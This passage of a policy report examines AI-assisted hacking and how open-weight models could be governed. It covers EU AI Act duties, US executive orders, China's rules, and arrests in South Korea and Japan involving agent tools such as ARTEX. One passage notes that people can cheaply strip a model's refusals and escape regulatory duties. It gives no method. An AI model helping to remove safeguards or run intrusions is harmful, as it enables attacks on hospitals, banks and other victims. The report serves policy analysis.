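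Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data is more promising for biology than for hacking. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered out material about biological threats with little effect on the model's other abilities. Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary skills that customers want. A model that can read a large program, find its mistakes and test a repair has most of what it needs to attack that program. Anthropic presents its research with AE Studio on modular training as another possible approach that is promising but not a finished safeguard.

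Governments could require hosts and routers to verify customers, look for signs of attacks and report what they find. Such a duty would have applied to most of the cases in the table. But the companies would have as much trouble telling legitimate testers from criminals as Anthropic does with its classifiers. Heavy use isn't suspicious in itself, because ordinary coding agents also use billions of tokens. Some hosts promise business customers that they will not store prompts, which makes later investigation harder. A criminal can also use a stolen account, or move to a host in a country without such rules.

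Checks on cloud customers would reach people who run their own copies of a model on rented machines. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. Identity checks could help police trace someone like BOSSAI's operator. The reporting requirement would probably miss such people, because running a model takes far less computing than training one, and a cloud company can't tell from the rental of a few chips whether the customer is translating documents or attacking a fire department.

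Limits on distribution work best before a model is first downloaded. Afterwards, a download site can remove the model and companies can stop using it, but neither step affects criminals who already have copies. For this reason, Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls have to act at the right chokepoints. One candidate is advanced chips, because developers need many of them to train a strong model. Chip controls could slow the next release, but they don't affect models that are already public.

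### The law in the EU, the United States and China

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act exempts developers from some documentation duties if they release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, but this exemption, in Article 53, does not cover models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, and the European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds.

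Article 55 requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, including by adversarial testing, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents to the authorities and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. These duties apply to any developer that places such a model on the EU market, wherever it is based, and a developer outside the EU must appoint a representative there. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August 2026.

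Parts of this regime are poorly suited to open-weight models. Protecting a model against theft makes little sense after the developer has released its weights publicly. Under Article 93, the Commission can ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but a recall can't remove copies that people already hold privately.

Efficient models can also fall below the computing threshold. DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and used 37 billion parameters to process each one. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, or a third of the threshold, though later models may exceed it.

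Someone who removes a model's refusals will usually fall outside these duties as well. Guidelines the Commission published in July 2025 treat a person who modifies a model as a new provider only if the changes use more than about a third of the computing that went into the original. A few thousand dollars of computing is far below that threshold. A criminal would ignore the duties anyway, but the gap also covers people who openly publish altered versions.

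American policy has mostly favoured open models. The Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* reports that the administration's July 2025 plan aimed to encourage them by giving startups and researchers better access to computing. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing for the release or distribution of models.

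The order does not distinguish between open and closed models, but officials did when they implemented it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the unpublished framework covers only closed models and rules out any reading that would restrict open ones after release. The next day, *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials had told companies the administration was considering extending the framework to open models. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3", since it depends on voluntary cooperation.

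The position was no clearer by the autumn. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes a further order and an agreement with industry on 29 September, when the vice president again stressed cooperation over regulation. Two weeks later the review framework was still secret, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that, among other things, the public did not know which models it covered.

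The United States has other ways to act against Chinese developers but has used them sparingly. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek to the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to a firm, but *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found in October that the government was relying more on limits to public procurement. Zhipu is already on the Entity List and still publishes leading open-weight models, so a listing does not stop a developer from releasing them.

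China's government promotes open models while regulating public AI services at home. The State Council, China's cabinet, used its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy to call for open-source projects with international influence. The House Homeland Security Committee, a critic of the policy, interprets this as a strategy to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. It adds that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models.

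China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. A provider that discovers illegal use must restrict or end the user's service, keep records and report it to the authorities. These duties seem to cover DeepSeek's service when someone in Zhuhai uses it, but they depend on the provider noticing the misuse. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public in China, so publishing weights for people abroad to run appears to fall outside them.

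### Arrests and prosecutions

Because models are hard to control, it is more important to catch the people who misuse them. Existing criminal law is mostly adequate, because sending an agent to break into a computer is still unauthorised access. In the June order, the White House created no new offence but instructed the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI for such crimes, under existing laws on computer intrusion, identity fraud and wire fraud.

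In the most informative case, police in Seoul accuse seven suspects of stealing 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations between September 2025 and October 2026, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). The alleged ringleader, aged 32, is in custody, and police have referred him to prosecutors. *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취* (유, 2026) describes this as South Korea's first arrest for large-scale hacking with generative AI.

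何 (2026), in *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資*, reports that the alleged ringleader searched for weaknesses with a website scanner before adopting AI about a year later. At the end of August 2026 he began using an AI coding agent and ARTEX, and he allegedly broke into 60 companies in the next 44 days. That leaves about 30 victims for the previous 12 months, so the rate rose roughly sixteenfold. He may also have spent more time on the crimes or chosen easier targets, and a court has not yet tested the figures. The comparison is still more direct than most public evidence because it covers the same person before and after he adopted AI.

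The case is weaker evidence that anyone can now hack, because the suspect had spent about three years carrying out simulated attacks at a security company. Korean coverage stressed that he had no formal training in computing and had taught himself from videos and blogs, but that job makes him more like the experienced Aur0ra operator than the beginner in the OALABS case.

His group allegedly demanded 360 million won from 38 organisations, an average of about $7,000 each. The 2025 extortionist had demanded at least $75,000. Cheap attacks may have made smaller demands worthwhile, though the Korean victims included private schools and golf courses that probably could not have paid much more.

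ARTEX was also used in the attacks on South Korean banks. *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (Lee, 2026) reports that Shinhan Bank put the number of affected customers at about 25,000, compared with 119 at KB Kookmin Bank and 89 at Hana Bank. The attacker was still unidentified in early October. Anyone could download ARTEX, so its use in both cases is only weak evidence about whether the arrested group was involved.

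Two arrests in Japan in July involved AI in a more limited way. *Tokyo teen accused of using ChatGPT in cyberattack* (The Tokyo Reporter, 2026) reports the arrest of an 18-year-old over an attack that compromised the data of 7.24 million users of an internet café chain's app. *Saitama boy, 15, used ChatGPT to hack Bandai anime streaming site* (The Tokyo Reporter, 2026) describes a student accused of forcing 46,000 cancellations at a streaming service. Both allegedly used ChatGPT, a closed service whose provider could have held records of their requests. Nothing in the accusations suggests that an agent ran either attack by itself.

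Prosecutors in Taiwan learned of the alleged BOSSAI hackers through a quarrel between an undertaker and a bereaved family. Crimes that require contact with victims or local buyers leave evidence unrelated to the model. A thief who sells card numbers online leaves less of that evidence, and may live in a country that will not cooperate. China, for example, does not extradite its own citizens.

Arrests are still rare compared with the apparent number of operators. The Straits Times' *Japan-led probe finds 1,000 servers likely used for AI-driven cyberattacks* (2026) reports that most of the suspected servers hosted tools such as ARTEX and that Japan's computer emergency response centre was tracking 600 to 700 of them. Some may belong to legitimate testers, and one operator may have rented several. Police can ask the companies that own the servers who was paying for them, but this helps only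 if the customer gave a real name.
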